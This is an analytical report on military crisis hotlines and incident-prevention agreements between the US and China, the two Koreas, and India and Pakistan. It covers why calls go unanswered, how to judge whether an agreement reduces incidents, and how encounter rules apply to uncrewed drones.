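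An officer who answers the telephone may have no authority to say anything. States can solve this by giving officers standing permission to make a holding reply, such as "We received your message at 3:40 and will call you by 9:00." The officer doesn't admit anything or accept the caller's version of events by saying this. The caller learns that the message arrived and when to expect an answer, so they have less reason to take the silence as preparation for an attack. States have to grant the permission before a crisis, because few officers would risk giving even this reply on their own initiative.

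The government that receives the call must then decide what it thinks happened. The unit involved may give a false account to protect itself, and ministries may disagree about what to concede. Agreeing on a time for the next contact limits the delay this causes. Letting search and rescue go ahead while the argument about fault continues also helps.

Finally, both sides have to follow up after a call. The Indian and Pakistani operations chiefs agreed in one call to stop firing, but Pakistan's foreign minister then gave an expiry date for the ceasefire, which the Indian Army denied. A short written confirmation after each call would reveal such a disagreement within hours. When the Pentagon and the Chinese military first discussed crisis communication as a working group in 2020, they agreed on the need for "post-crisis assessment" as well as timely contact, the South China Morning Post reported.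 An assessment could establish which step failed if each side had logged when it received and answered each message.

### The silences of 1999, 2022 and 2023

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office, but China did not accept this explanation. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, according to Karson and Koh. President Jiang Zemin spoke to President Bill Clinton on 14 May, a week after the bombing.

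The silence in August 2022 followed Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and accounts differ on whether China suspended the telephone line. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* states that Beijing suspended the hotline that month. The Watch writes more loosely that China "cut off direct military dialogue". Karson and Koh say that China never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link.

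The Chinese Foreign Ministry's announcement of 5 August 2022 supports Karson and Koh. The ministry cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks, and the MMCA meetings. It also suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate and drug control. It did not list the telephone link among these measures. Later coverage probably confused the cancelled meetings with the unused line. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* mentions only meetings when describing the same suspension.

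Karson and Koh think the cancellations made the link "effectively unusable". But China had not formally closed the line, so it could start answering again without announcing a reversal.

On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry confirmed five days later that it had declined because, it said, the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries. Beijing had received and considered the request before refusing it, although press accounts often describe the call as unanswered.

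Contacts remained poor for most of that year. American officials complained that Beijing "consistently denied or ignored" requests for defence talks at several levels, according to a report carried by the U.S. Air Force. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore the talks. The top American and Chinese generals spoke that December, and the following year Austin welcomed plans for calls between theatre commanders and another crisis working group, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command.

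### Unable to answer, or unwilling

One explanation for these silences is that Chinese officers are not allowed to answer until the leadership has decided what to say. The Chinese military belongs to the Communist Party, and in many units a commander shares authority with a political commissar. Anything an officer tells the Americans could commit the government to a version of events that the leadership later rejects. He has little to gain from answering and could lose his career if he answers badly. Dismissals of senior generals in recent years have probably made officers more careful. If this explanation is right, calls can go unanswered when the other side most wants a reply, even without hostile intent, because everyone is waiting for instructions.

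The first day of the 2001 Hainan incident fits that account well, since the American ambassador believed Chinese officials did not take calls until they had agreed on a position.

The other explanation is that Beijing uses silence as a signal. Sending a protest note carries no risk for China, so the reader learns little from it, which is consistent with Fearon's account of cheap talk. Refusing to talk while ships and aircraft are operating close together increases the danger to China as well, so its displeasure is more believable. The refusal also denies Washington the reassurance that it can provoke China and then manage the consequences by telephone. Karson and Koh favour this explanation for 2022 and see the unused link as part of a wider display of displeasure.

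Timing helps to separate the two. Pelosi's visit did not surprise Chinese leaders, and they had plenty of time to decide what their officers could say. Biden and Xi had discussed Taiwan by telephone on 28 July, five days before she landed. The 1999 embassy bombing did surprise them, and a day or two of confusion would be understandable. But by 10 May the Foreign Ministry had announced that it was postponing high-level military contacts, so the leadership had evidently settled on a response. Jiang took Clinton's call four days later.

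The balloon case is harder still to explain as paralysis. The defence ministry publicly gave its reason for not taking the call, and China's most senior diplomat, Wang Yi, met Secretary of State Antony Blinken in Munich on 18 February while the military channel stayed shut. A government that could send Wang to that meeting could also have authorised a call. Centralised control probably explains why calls go unanswered in the first hours of a crisis, and deliberate refusal probably explains most of the silence in the days that follow. The two can also work together, since leaders who want to send a signal need only withhold the instruction their subordinates are waiting for.

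Holding replies, which only confirm that a message has arrived, would provide a better test of why calls go unanswered than past cases do. If China allowed its duty officers to send these replies, and they did so on ordinary days but went silent in the next crisis, fear of speaking without instructions would no longer be a good explanation. If the officers confirmed receipt within minutes but the substantive answer took two days, the delay would lie with the more senior officials deciding how to respond. Logs of routine test calls alone could not show which explanation is right, because the line would work on quiet days under either one.

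Which measures are worth building depends on why a call goes unanswered. Prepared forms and standing permissions help when an officer wants to reply but lacks permission. They do little when the leadership has decided to say nothing. Washington then needs other routes, such as embassies and direct radio contact between the two sides' ships and pilots.

### Beijing's case against safety rules

China also objects in principle to making encounters safer. Chinese officers and scholars have compared crisis channels to a seat belt that makes a speeding driver feel safe enough to go faster. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace, and he advised other countries to mind their own business.

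The argument rests on what economists call moral hazard. The expected number of collisions in a year is the number of flights multiplied by the chance of a collision on each flight. Suppose good rules cut that chance by 30 percent. If the United States then flew 43 percent more missions, the expected number of collisions would be back where it started, because 1.43 × 0.7 is about 1. Even a smaller increase would leave China worse off, because it objects to the surveillance itself. On this view, the danger helps China by restraining American behaviour, and a hotline would weaken that restraint.

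The United States replies that the danger of the flights does not determine how many it makes. It flies to gather intelligence and because it holds that the law allows it to, and it resumed the flights on 7 May 2001, about five weeks after the Hainan collision. US officials add that the risk comes from fighters passing too close, which China could stop without conceding anything about the flights.

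The reply fits what happened in 2001 but is weaker as a general rule, because one resumption of flights after one crisis doesn't show that commanders ignore risk when they plan each mission. Comparing flight numbers before and after the rules of 2014 and 2015 would be more informative, especially if the comparison also covered the months after August 2022, when the meetings stopped. If the seat-belt argument is right, flights should have risen after the rules came in and fallen after the meetings stopped, allowing for other causes such as tension over Taiwan. The United States publishes no full count of its flights. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a Beijing research group, estimates them from the signals that aircraft broadcast, but pilots can turn those signals off.

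The same disagreement can stop a meeting from taking place. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *PLA a 'No-Show' for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020) accused the Chinese military of declining to attend MMCA talks that both sides had scheduled for 14 to 16 December 2020. China's navy replied that the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda. This was nearly two years before Pelosi went to Taiwan, so her visit can't be the only reason these contacts fail.

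### Korea: calls every day and no answer

North Korea went further and stopped answering South Korea's calls altogether on 7 April 2023. The two Koreas had a liaison line and military lines along both coasts, which officials tested every morning and afternoon. Southern officials kept calling on schedule. The daily tests allowed Seoul to learn within hours that something had changed, but they could not make the North answer.

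The hotlines were set up partly because of a disputed boundary at sea. The 1953 armistice set a dividing line on land but not at sea. That August the UN Command, the US-led force that had fought for the South, drew the Northern Limit Line to keep its own ships from going too far north. South Korea treats it as the boundary in practice. North Korea rejects it and in 1999 declared a line further south in the Yellow Sea, where the two navies fought that year and again in 2002 and 2009.

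The military agreement that the two defence ministers signed in Pyongyang on 19 September 2018 avoided defining a sea boundary by naming places instead of a line. Both sides promised to stop live firing and naval exercises in the Yellow Sea between the South Korean island of Deokjeok and the North Korean island of Cho. Crews had to broadcast two warnings before firing warning shots, a rule they could follow without a telephone. People in Seoul still measured the zone from the Northern Limit Line. About 85 kilometres of it lay south of the line and 50 kilometres north, and critics accused the government of giving up more water than it got. The agreement left the limits of a planned joint fishing area to a military committee, which never met.

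Calls had gone unanswered for seven months when the agreement collapsed. After the North launched a spy satellite in November 2023, the South suspended the agreement's no-fly zone, and a day later the North said it was no longer bound by any of the agreement. In January 2024 the North fired about 200 shells into the sea near the southern island of Yeonpyeong, inside the former buffer zone. The South suspended the rest of the agreement that June. A working hotline might not have saved the agreement, since both governments were acting deliberately, but the lack of one was a risk because neither had a direct way to explain an accident.

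The UN Command has its own telephone line to the North Korean army at Panmunjom, the village where the two sides meet in the border zone. The North ignored calls on that line too between 2013 and 2018, so UN Command staff read their messages across the border through a megaphone. The North has been more willing to use the line since. In October 2024 its army notified the American side that it was about to cut its roads and railways to the South and fortify the border, and said it was giving notice to prevent a misjudgement.

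This line can carry Seoul's messages, but Pyongyang doesn't have to reply. In July 2025 South Korea wanted to return six North Koreans whose boats had drifted south. It sent the plan through the UN Command twice and got no reply. When the boat carrying them reached the maritime boundary, North Korean vessels were waiting at the handover point, so the message had evidently reached someone with authority to act on it. The North had kept silent towards the South as a matter of policy, which is strong evidence that a state may receive a call and choose not to answer.

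Lee Jae-myung, South Korea's president since June 2025, has promised to restore the 2018 agreement in stages. In November 2025 his defence ministry proposed military talks on where the land border runs, because many of its markers had disappeared and northern soldiers kept crossing it. The North did not respond. In February 2026 the South's unification minister said that Seoul would move to restore the no-fly zone first. The direct lines were still out of use, and the UN Command remained the substitute channel.

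### The promised US–China memorandum

American officials have described their military contacts with China more warmly since 2025. After meeting his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Malaysia that autumn, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the two would hold further meetings to settle the details of new channels, according to Liberal.gr's *Politico* (2025). In July 2026 Smith, a senior Pentagon official, told guests at the Chinese embassy that his department was repairing a "once-broken" channel and that he wanted communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics" (*DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*). China has not accepted that principle in practice, as its conduct in 2022 and 2023 showed.

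The most concrete promise came after Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Chinese text included the channel for AI incidents in the summit's eight numbered results but placed the promise of a memorandum after them.

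Officials from both militaries then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November as the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. Cynthia Carras, who is responsible for China policy at the Pentagon, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. They discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which summarises the Pentagon's statement.

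UA.News wrongly called the November 2026 meeting the group's first. A Pentagon press release quoted by LatestLY (2020) announced a first meeting, by video, on 28 and 29 October 2020. China's defence ministry counted the 2026 meeting as the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. UA.News may have shortened a true statement, because its report later calls the meeting the first of its kind since China announced the memorandum. The Pentagon used the word "annual", but on these counts the group has met four times in six years.

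By early December 2026 neither government had announced signing the memorandum. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, described the work as slow because of differing views within the US administration. The fullest account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the South China Morning Post in November, as relayed by Taiwan's United Daily News. In that account, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department appeared to disagree about the memorandum's scope. One source thought Beijing wanted to finish the document, while officials in Washington could not agree how far to cooperate with China.

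That reverses the usual complaint that Washington wants to talk and Beijing does not. So far it is weak evidence of whether China would answer in a crisis, since a government can gain from a signing ceremony and still decline the next call. The concern about scope has merit, though. An anonymous Chinese analyst in the same account said the working group was too junior, and that the existing arrangements suited close encounters between ships or aircraft but could not cope with a crisis over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons. A wider memorandum would cover the crises that matter most, but also those in which each government has the strongest reasons to control what its officers say.

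Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* noted in mid-November that the governments had not disclosed the procedures, who could activate the channels, or what either side would have to do. Those details will matter more than the agreement's title. A useful text would shorten the 48 hours, name a duty office at each end, and let the officer there confirm receipt without seeking approval. It would also bar either side from cancelling the test calls in protest. That term would be the hardest to obtain, because Beijing has found such cancellations useful as a signal.

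## Judging whether a channel reduces incidents

If Washington and Beijing sign their memorandum on crisis communication, officials will probably judge it by the number of dangerous encounters in the years that follow. But that number can fall for unrelated reasons, or rise even if the memorandum is working. In several rivalries, incidents have fallen sharply around the time governments signed an agreement or resumed talks, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the agreement.

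### Four different results

A channel might reduce the number of incidents, make them less severe, stop them from escalating, or give each side better information. Rules about distances and signals work before a collision, so they should affect the number and severity of incidents. Governments mostly use a hotline afterwards, so a study that counts collisions will probably miss its effect. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) describes the MMCA working group as a way to reduce the risk of "unsafe and unprofessional encounters", so it is fair to judge its meetings by how crews behave, but not by whether China answers the telephone after a crash.

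The number of incidents and their severity can change differently. In 2017 India counted 881 ceasefire violations in Kashmir, and 30 people died on the Indian side, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Ceasefire Violations in Kashmir* (2018). In 2020 India counted 5,133 violations and 46 deaths. Violations rose almost sixfold but deaths by only about half, so deaths per 100 violations fell from 3.4 to 0.9.

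An evaluator must judge escalation by what governments did after an incident, such as whether they sent reinforcements and how many hours passed before they first spoke. The call between the Indian and Pakistani operations chiefs on 10 May 2025 does well on this measure because it ended four days of fighting. But it doesn't show whether their weekly calls had prevented earlier incidents.

Better information is the hardest result of a channel to observe. The best sign of it is that a government changes its plans or its public account after a call. The number of calls is a poor substitute. The Indian and Pakistani officers speak every Tuesday, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that a call on any other day usually means tension is rising. Extra calls therefore coincide with more violence, even if they help to reduce it.

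### Why a falling count can mislead

An evaluator first needs to know the exposure, which is the number of encounters, patrols or flights in which an incident could have happened. Suppose two navies have 40 incidents in 400 encounters in the year before an agreement, and 30 incidents in 200 encounters in the year after. The number of incidents has fallen by 25 percent, but the share of encounters that lead to an incident has risen from 10 percent to 15 percent.

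The rate isn't always the better measure, though. If the agreement created a no-patrol area, the fall from 400 encounters to 200 may be its main achievement, and dividing by encounters would hide it. An evaluator should report both figures and say which one the agreement was meant to change.

The timing of agreements and talks makes it hard to judge whether they reduce incidents. Governments often sign agreements when relations are improving, and better relations would reduce incidents anyway. The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) concludes from China's record of cancelled meetings that Beijing uses military talks to reward or punish the United States. If that is right, talks mostly take place in months when Chinese pilots have other reasons to avoid incidents.

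Governments also sign agreements after unusually bad periods. The US–China memoranda of 2014 followed two near misses, and India and Pakistan renewed their ceasefire in February 2021 after their worst year since 2003. A more ordinary year tends to follow a very bad one, even if nobody does anything. Comparing only the year before an agreement with the year after it will therefore overstate the agreement's effect.

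Changes in reporting can also affect the number of recorded incidents. In 2022 the US Navy told its commands to report incidents with Russian forces when in doubt. If crews obeyed, the recorded number would have gone up even with no change in Russian behaviour. A government that wants warmer relations can stop publicising incidents, which would make an agreement look successful to anyone who relies on newspapers.

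A state sometimes shifts its pressure to a kind of activity that nobody is counting. Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, reports that China halved its air missions near Taiwan in the first half of 2026 but increased its coastguard patrols. According to a summary by Taiwan's Central News Agency, the likely reasons include better US–China relations, unofficial contacts between Beijing and Taipei, and an anti-corruption campaign in the Chinese military, none of which is a safety agreement.

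Daily flight counts follow politics even more closely. *In The Summit's Shadow* (Connell and Walberg, 2026) reports 274 Chinese military flights around Taiwan in May 2026, compared with 458 in May 2025. There were none on 14 and 15 May 2026, when President Trump was meeting President Xi in Beijing. These figures count flights, not dangerous behaviour, but they show how quickly Chinese leaders can reduce activity.

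A list of hotline calls compiled from news reports will overrepresent failures. If a duty officer prevents a crisis by explaining a stray aircraft within ten minutes, neither government has much reason to announce it. An unanswered call often reaches the press because the side that made it wants to complain.

Serious incidents are also rare, so their number can fall by chance alone. Suppose a channel halves them, from four a year to two. The expected totals are then 12 in the three years before the agreement and 6 in the three years after. If the agreement had no effect, each of those 18 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and there would still be about a 12 percent chance of six or fewer falling in the later one.

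So even if the channel works and the totals match expectations, a sceptic can reasonably attribute them to luck. With six years of data from before the channel opened and six from after, the expected totals would be 24 and 12, and the chance of luck alone producing a reduction at least that large would fall to about 3 percent. But few governments keep their policies stable for 12 years. The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent. One tense week can produce several, so luck can explain even larger differences.

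### US and Soviet ships after 1972

INCSEA has the best reputation of any agreement of this kind. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the number of incidents "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade. This is a historian's description, not a yearly count, so it doesn't give the rate of incidents or the size of the fall.

At least two other changes could have reduced incidents in the same years. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the historian David Winkler attributes the earlier incidents to the Soviet naval build-up and the American war in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets close together. The United States withdrew its forces from Vietnam in 1973, which removed one reason for the fleets to meet. Relations between the two governments were also improving. The first round of talks took place in October 1971, in the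 same week that they announced President Nixon's visit to Moscow, and the second ended days before he left.

The agreement probably contributed something through its ban on simulated attacks and its annual review. A good test would compare the number of simulated attacks per encounter before and after 1972, because the end of the Vietnam War would not obviously change how a captain behaved once he met an American ship.

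Later events suggest that INCSEA's effect depends on political relations. The agreement was still in force on 12 April 2016, when a Russian jet passed an estimated 30 feet from the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported that the United States had complained of several aggressive encounters over the previous year. The two navies reaffirmed the agreement that June. The rules and the review had not changed, but Russia's relations with the West were much worse by then.

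### Firing across the Line of Control

The numbers from Kashmir are far larger, so chance is not a serious explanation for the changes. The main problem is the quality of the figures. In FactChecker's *Ceasefire violations have increased 14 times in the current NDA rule*, the Indian scholar Happymon Jacob says that India and Pakistan have no agreed way of counting violations. In general, all the firing in one area within 24 hours of the first shot counts as one violation, so a single rifle shot would count the same as a day of shelling with tens of thousands of rounds.

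Official totals of ceasefire violations for 2017 differ even within one country. The Pakistani military's press office counted 1,140, and its operations directorate counted 1,299. India's government reported 881 to parliament, but Deccan Herald's *Ceasefire violations by Pakistan along J&K border declined sharply in 2021* (2021) gives 971. India's tallies cover violations by Pakistan, so part of the gap between the two countries' totals comes from each blaming the other.

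Outsiders can't easily check any of these figures. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Pakistan's press office verifies a violation within an hour by asking the officer in charge of the nearest post. Journalists could visit the line only on trips guided by the military. United Nations observers could not go there independently and did not publish their data.

Still, no plausible counting error could explain such large changes in the number of violations. Jacob's figures, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, fall from almost 5,800 violations in 2002 to four in 2004, the first full year after the ceasefire of November 2003. The number later rose while the ceasefire was formally in place. IndiaSpend's *Pakistan Ceasefire Violations Up 9 Times In 4 Years* found a ninefold increase between 2011 and 2014. Deccan Herald puts the total at nearly 3,000 in 2018 and 3,289 in 2019. India's Home Ministry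 counted 5,133 in 2020, according to The Kashmir Walla's *2020 records highest number of ceasefire violations between India, Pakistan*.

After the two armies renewed the ceasefire in February 2021, the firing almost stopped again. Ajay Bhatt, India's junior defence minister, told parliament in 2023 that there had been "just three incidents" since then and no shelling, Kashmir Observer reported. The Indian reply reprinted in The Defence Space's *Fatal Casualties of Indian Soldiers During the Last 3 Years* (2023) lists 24 soldiers killed in 2020, four in 2021, and none in 2022 or the first half of 2023. A government is less likely to miscount deaths among its own soldiers than gunfire, so these figures make the reported fall in firing more believable.

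The hotline can't explain these swings, because the two armies had the same line in 2002, when the firing was at its worst, and in 2004.

Political decisions explain much more. According to the Carnegie Endowment's interviews in Pakistan, President Pervez Musharraf stopped militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir in 2003 to help start peace talks. He was also under heavy American and British pressure. In 2021 India had tens of thousands of troops facing China in Ladakh, so it may have wanted quiet on its front with Pakistan.

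Jacob puts more weight on local causes. He argues that the violations grow out of events at the front, such as the building of new bunkers, and that higher commands generally don't plan them. Pakistani interviewees agreed that soldiers often test a new post commander on the other side with gunfire, but they also said that using mortars needs some political clearance. Local friction can explain why one sector is worse than its neighbour in a given month, but it can't easily explain why soldiers along the whole line twice stopped firing almost at once.

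In May 2018, the Indian and Pakistani operations chiefs agreed over the hotline to "fully implement the ceasefire understanding of 2003 in letter and spirit", much the same promise they made over it in 2021. The Carnegie Endowment dates a decline in violations from the 2018 call, but India's count of violations for that year was still about three times the 2017 figure, and the next two years were worse. The hotline let the two armies quickly carry out a decision to stop firing, which is valuable, but it didn't make their governments want to stop.

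The low numbers after 2021 also did not measure the danger of a larger war. The fighting of May 2025 followed one of the quietest periods on the line in decades, because a ceasefire between two armies does not cover attacks like the one at Pahalgam.

### Chinese interceptions of American aircraft

In October 2023 the Pentagon announced that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky interceptions of American planes since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous decade. Ely Ratner, then the assistant secretary of defense for the Indo-Pacific, said the total was nearly 300 if interceptions of allied and partner aircraft were included. According to an account published by the US Air Force Reserve's 315th Airlift Wing, he was counting cases in which Chinese crews manoeuvred recklessly, released flares or chaff (strips that confuse radar), or approached too fast or too close.

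That description doesn't specify how close is too close. Air & Space Forces Magazine described cases in which fighters came within 10 feet, and one in which an armed fighter stayed within 30 feet for about 15 minutes. In another account, the US Navy used a stricter rule and reported over 100 interceptions within 100 feet of US and allied aircraft in the last few years. Both totals may be right, but they use different criteria, so comparing them can't show a trend. The Pentagon released details of only 15 of the 180 cases, according to *China's air and maritime coercion* by ASPI, an Australian defence think tank, so outsiders can't check the count.

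Most interceptions are safe. General Kenneth Wilsbach, who commanded US air forces in the Pacific, told a conference that it was "not uncommon" for American aircraft to be intercepted 10 times a day, according to The Washington Times (2023). If that were the average, there would have been about 7,300 interceptions in two years, and roughly 2.5 percent of them would have been risky. If the average were only two a day, about 12 percent would have been risky. An evaluator can't tell what share of Chinese interceptions were risky without knowing the total number.

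KTVZ's *China's unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off* dates the decline from an unsafe interception in late October 2023, a few weeks before Xi met President Biden in California. Bloomberg's *US Says China Curbs 'Dangerous' Military Acts After Xi Met Biden* (2023) reports that Admiral John Aquilino, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, said in December that he had seen no dangerous acts since that meeting.

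The US and Chinese militaries did not resume their talks on operational safety until April 2024. Defence officials were already describing a reduction in unsafe behaviour before that session, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. The resumption therefore can't have caused the initial fall. Nor can the suspension of the talks fully explain the earlier rise, because the Pentagon's count of 180 cases starts in autumn 2021 and Beijing did not suspend the talks until August 2022. Monthly figures would show how many of those cases came before the suspension.

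In the US Department of Defense's *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS* (2024), Ratner attributed the "substantial decline" to two other things, publicising the interceptions and very senior diplomacy. Diplomacy seems the stronger explanation. The interception in late October happened only days after the Pentagon released its videos, so publicity had no immediate effect. Ratner had also called the interceptions a "centralized campaign". If so, Chinese leaders could end it with an order, and they had an obvious reason to do so before a summit. However, Ratner was judging a policy he had helped to run.

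American officials have repeated the claim without giving a new total. The Pentagon's summary of its 2024 report on China's military mentions a reduction since late 2023 compared with the previous two years. The latest account, Newsmax's *Chinese Fighters Flew Risky Maneuvers Near Taiwan Jets* (2026), relays a February 2026 Financial Times report and calls the drop significant, also without a number. There is therefore no later figure to compare with the baseline of about 90 a year.

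The fall in risky interceptions probably isn't explained by fewer American flights. The Beijing-based South China Sea Probing Initiative counted about 1,200 American reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea in 2025, a moderate increase on 2024, according to Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks*. The group has no interest in making China's critics look good, and its figure implies that the rate of risky interceptions fell along with the number. But much of the increase came from unmanned aircraft, which Chinese pilots may treat differently.

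The table sets out the figures and the main alternatives to the agreement or channel as an explanation.

| Rivals | Counting rule | Before | After | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1972 | Naval Historical Foundation gives a description and no count | Frequent incidents | A "substantial" fall over a decade | Better relations; US withdrawal from Vietnam |
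| India and Pakistan, 2003 | Violations; the countries have no agreed method | Almost 5,800 in 2002 | 4 in 2004 | Musharraf's halt to infiltration; US and British pressure |
| India and Pakistan, 2021 | Violations by Pakistan, as India counts them | 5,133 in 2020 | 3 from February 2021 to mid-2023 | India's standoff with China |
| China and United States, 2023 | Risky interceptions, as the Pentagon judges them | More than 180 in two years | Fewer, with no number | The Biden–Xi summit; publicity |

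### Whether a disputed boundary weakens the effect

An agreement might work well in undisputed water and badly around a disputed islet. The cleanest way to test this is to compare how the rate of incidents changes in the two places. Suppose that after an agreement the rate falls from 10 percent in both places to 5 percent in undisputed water and 9 percent near the islet. The improvement near the islet is then 4 percentage points smaller. This comparison removes the effect of causes that influence both places equally, such as better relations between the two states, but it fails if ships move from one place to the other.

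Kashmir comes closest to having the right data. India counts ceasefire violations along the Line of Control separately from those along the international border further south, whose status India and Pakistan dispute less. In 2017 it counted 771 violations along the Line of Control and 110 along the border. In 2018 its defence minister reported 942 and 490, although the year was far from over. Violations had already risen by 22 percent along the Line of Control and had more than quadrupled along the less disputed border.

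Disagreement about the line therefore didn't cause the change that year. The Carnegie Endowment treats fire along the border as a sign that tension between the capitals has risen, which fits these figures. The comparison is imperfect because India's Ministry of Defence places the Line of Control under the army and the border under a separate force, and the two may report differently. Jacob also thinks that uncertainty about where the line runs sometimes leads to firing, so this uncertainty may matter locally even if it doesn't explain the yearly totals.

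The 2003 ceasefire points the same way, since soldiers stopped firing on the unmapped Siachen Glacier as well as along the mapped line.

China's conduct towards American allies fits the opposite view. According to the Pentagon's summary, Chinese forces have become more careful around American forces but still fly unsafely near allied ones. Newsmax reported that Chinese aircraft fired flares at a Taiwanese F-16 on 29 December 2025 and, earlier that month, at Philippine patrol aircraft over the disputed Spratly Islands. Japan and the Philippines each have a channel with China and also dispute territory with it, whereas the United States claims none of the disputed territory.

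We would expect that pattern if territorial disputes weaken channels, but it has other explanations. China has more to fear from a collision with an American aircraft, and it had a summit with Washington to protect. Hu Bo, director of the South China Sea Probing Initiative, blames provocations by Japan and the Philippines. Most of the US cases also concern surveillance in the exclusive economic zone, which China disputes on other grounds, so they don't show how a channel works without a dispute.

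These cases give only weak evidence that disagreement over an agreement's scope reduces its effect. Such disagreement seems to matter most when a rule depends on location, as INCSEA's did in the Black Sea in 1988, but even there a wider scope probably would not have prevented the collisions.

### Statistics, archives and experiments

Comparing many pairs of countries could help separate the effect of an agreement from the politics of one rivalry. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna (2003) did this for ceasefires in *Scraps of Paper?*. She studied how long peace lasted after wars between states since the Second World War, estimating the risk of renewed war over time. She controlled for influences such as how decisively one side had won and how deadly the war had been. Peace tended to last longer where agreements were stronger. Demilitarised zones and joint commissions for settling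 disputes were among the measures that seemed to help.

Her controls deal with part of the selection problem by comparing the effects of agreements among wars that ended in similar ways, but they can't capture everything the two governments knew about each other's intentions when they signed. She also measures a return to war, which is much rarer and graver than a near miss between aircraft. The study is better evidence for no-patrol areas and border commissions than for a telephone line between countries that have not recently fought.

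Archives can show what a hotline did in a particular crisis. The US State Department has published the hotline messages that President Lyndon Johnson and Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin exchanged during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were going to the scene only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

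This is good evidence that the hotline improved the information available, because the Soviet leader learned the purpose of a flight he might otherwise have misread, and he acted on what he learned. But two days later he used the same link to warn that Moscow might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A researcher who read only the first exchange would conclude that the hotline calmed the crisis, but might conclude from the second alone that it sped up the threats.

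Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem, because researchers decide who gets to communicate. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter had people play a game for money in which a defender could threaten a potential attacker at no cost. The threats deterred attackers in the early rounds, although they should have no effect in a simple cheap-talk model such as Fearon's. Defenders who had made threats also became more willing to fight.

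The second finding suggests that more communication isn't always safer. However, the game was about threats, and a crisis channel mostly needs to carry explanations of accidents. A war game could test such a channel more directly by giving some teams a hotline and others none, then confronting all of them with the same collision. It would still leave out one of the main reasons real calls go unanswered, which is that officials fear that saying the wrong thing will end their careers.

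### A checklist for an evaluator

1. Decide before looking at the figures whether the channel should reduce the number of incidents, their severity, escalation or misunderstanding. Choose a measure for each one that applies.
2. Write down what counts as an incident and who decides. Keep the rule the same for the whole period, and get the other side's count if it has one.
3. Collect the number of encounters as well as the number of incidents, and report both the count and the rate.
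4. Put the figures in order by month. If incidents started to fall before the agreement took effect, something else caused at least the beginning of the fall.
5. Go back several years before the signing, so that one terrible year doesn't become the baseline.
6. Find out whether the channel already existed when incidents were at their worst. If it did, look for the political decision that changed.
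7. Check whether the pressure has moved to coastguards, militias, allies or another stretch of the boundary.
8. Compare the change with what happened somewhere the agreement does not apply, or where the parties disagree about whether it does.
9. Ask both governments for logs of routine calls, crisis calls and unanswered calls, including the time of each reply. Newspapers will miss most of the calls that worked.
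10. Work out how likely the result would be if the agreement had done nothing. With only a few serious incidents a year, three years of data will rarely settle the matter.

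## Encounter rules for drones and other military AI systems

INCSEA and the agreements modelled on it were written for craft with people on board. They rely on a captain to keep clear of the other ship and a pilot to answer the radio. But many craft now operating in disputed places have no crew. Some are controlled from a distant base, and others follow a programme for hours without contact. States that agree on where an agreement applies can therefore still disagree about whether it covers a drone.

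### Whether a drone is a ship or an aircraft

Under the law of the sea convention, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. An agreement that uses this definition therefore excludes uncrewed patrol boats. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, finds that both the US–China memorandum of 2014 and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) appear to exclude uncrewed ships. CUES does cover aerial drones, but INCSEA covers only crewed aircraft.

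Extending the definitions would not be enough, because the lists of forbidden acts protect people. Under the 2014 memorandum, commanders should not point lasers at the other side's personnel. According to Shugart, a retired US submarine officer, the memorandum gives no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link, although either could leave the drone unable to avoid a ship.

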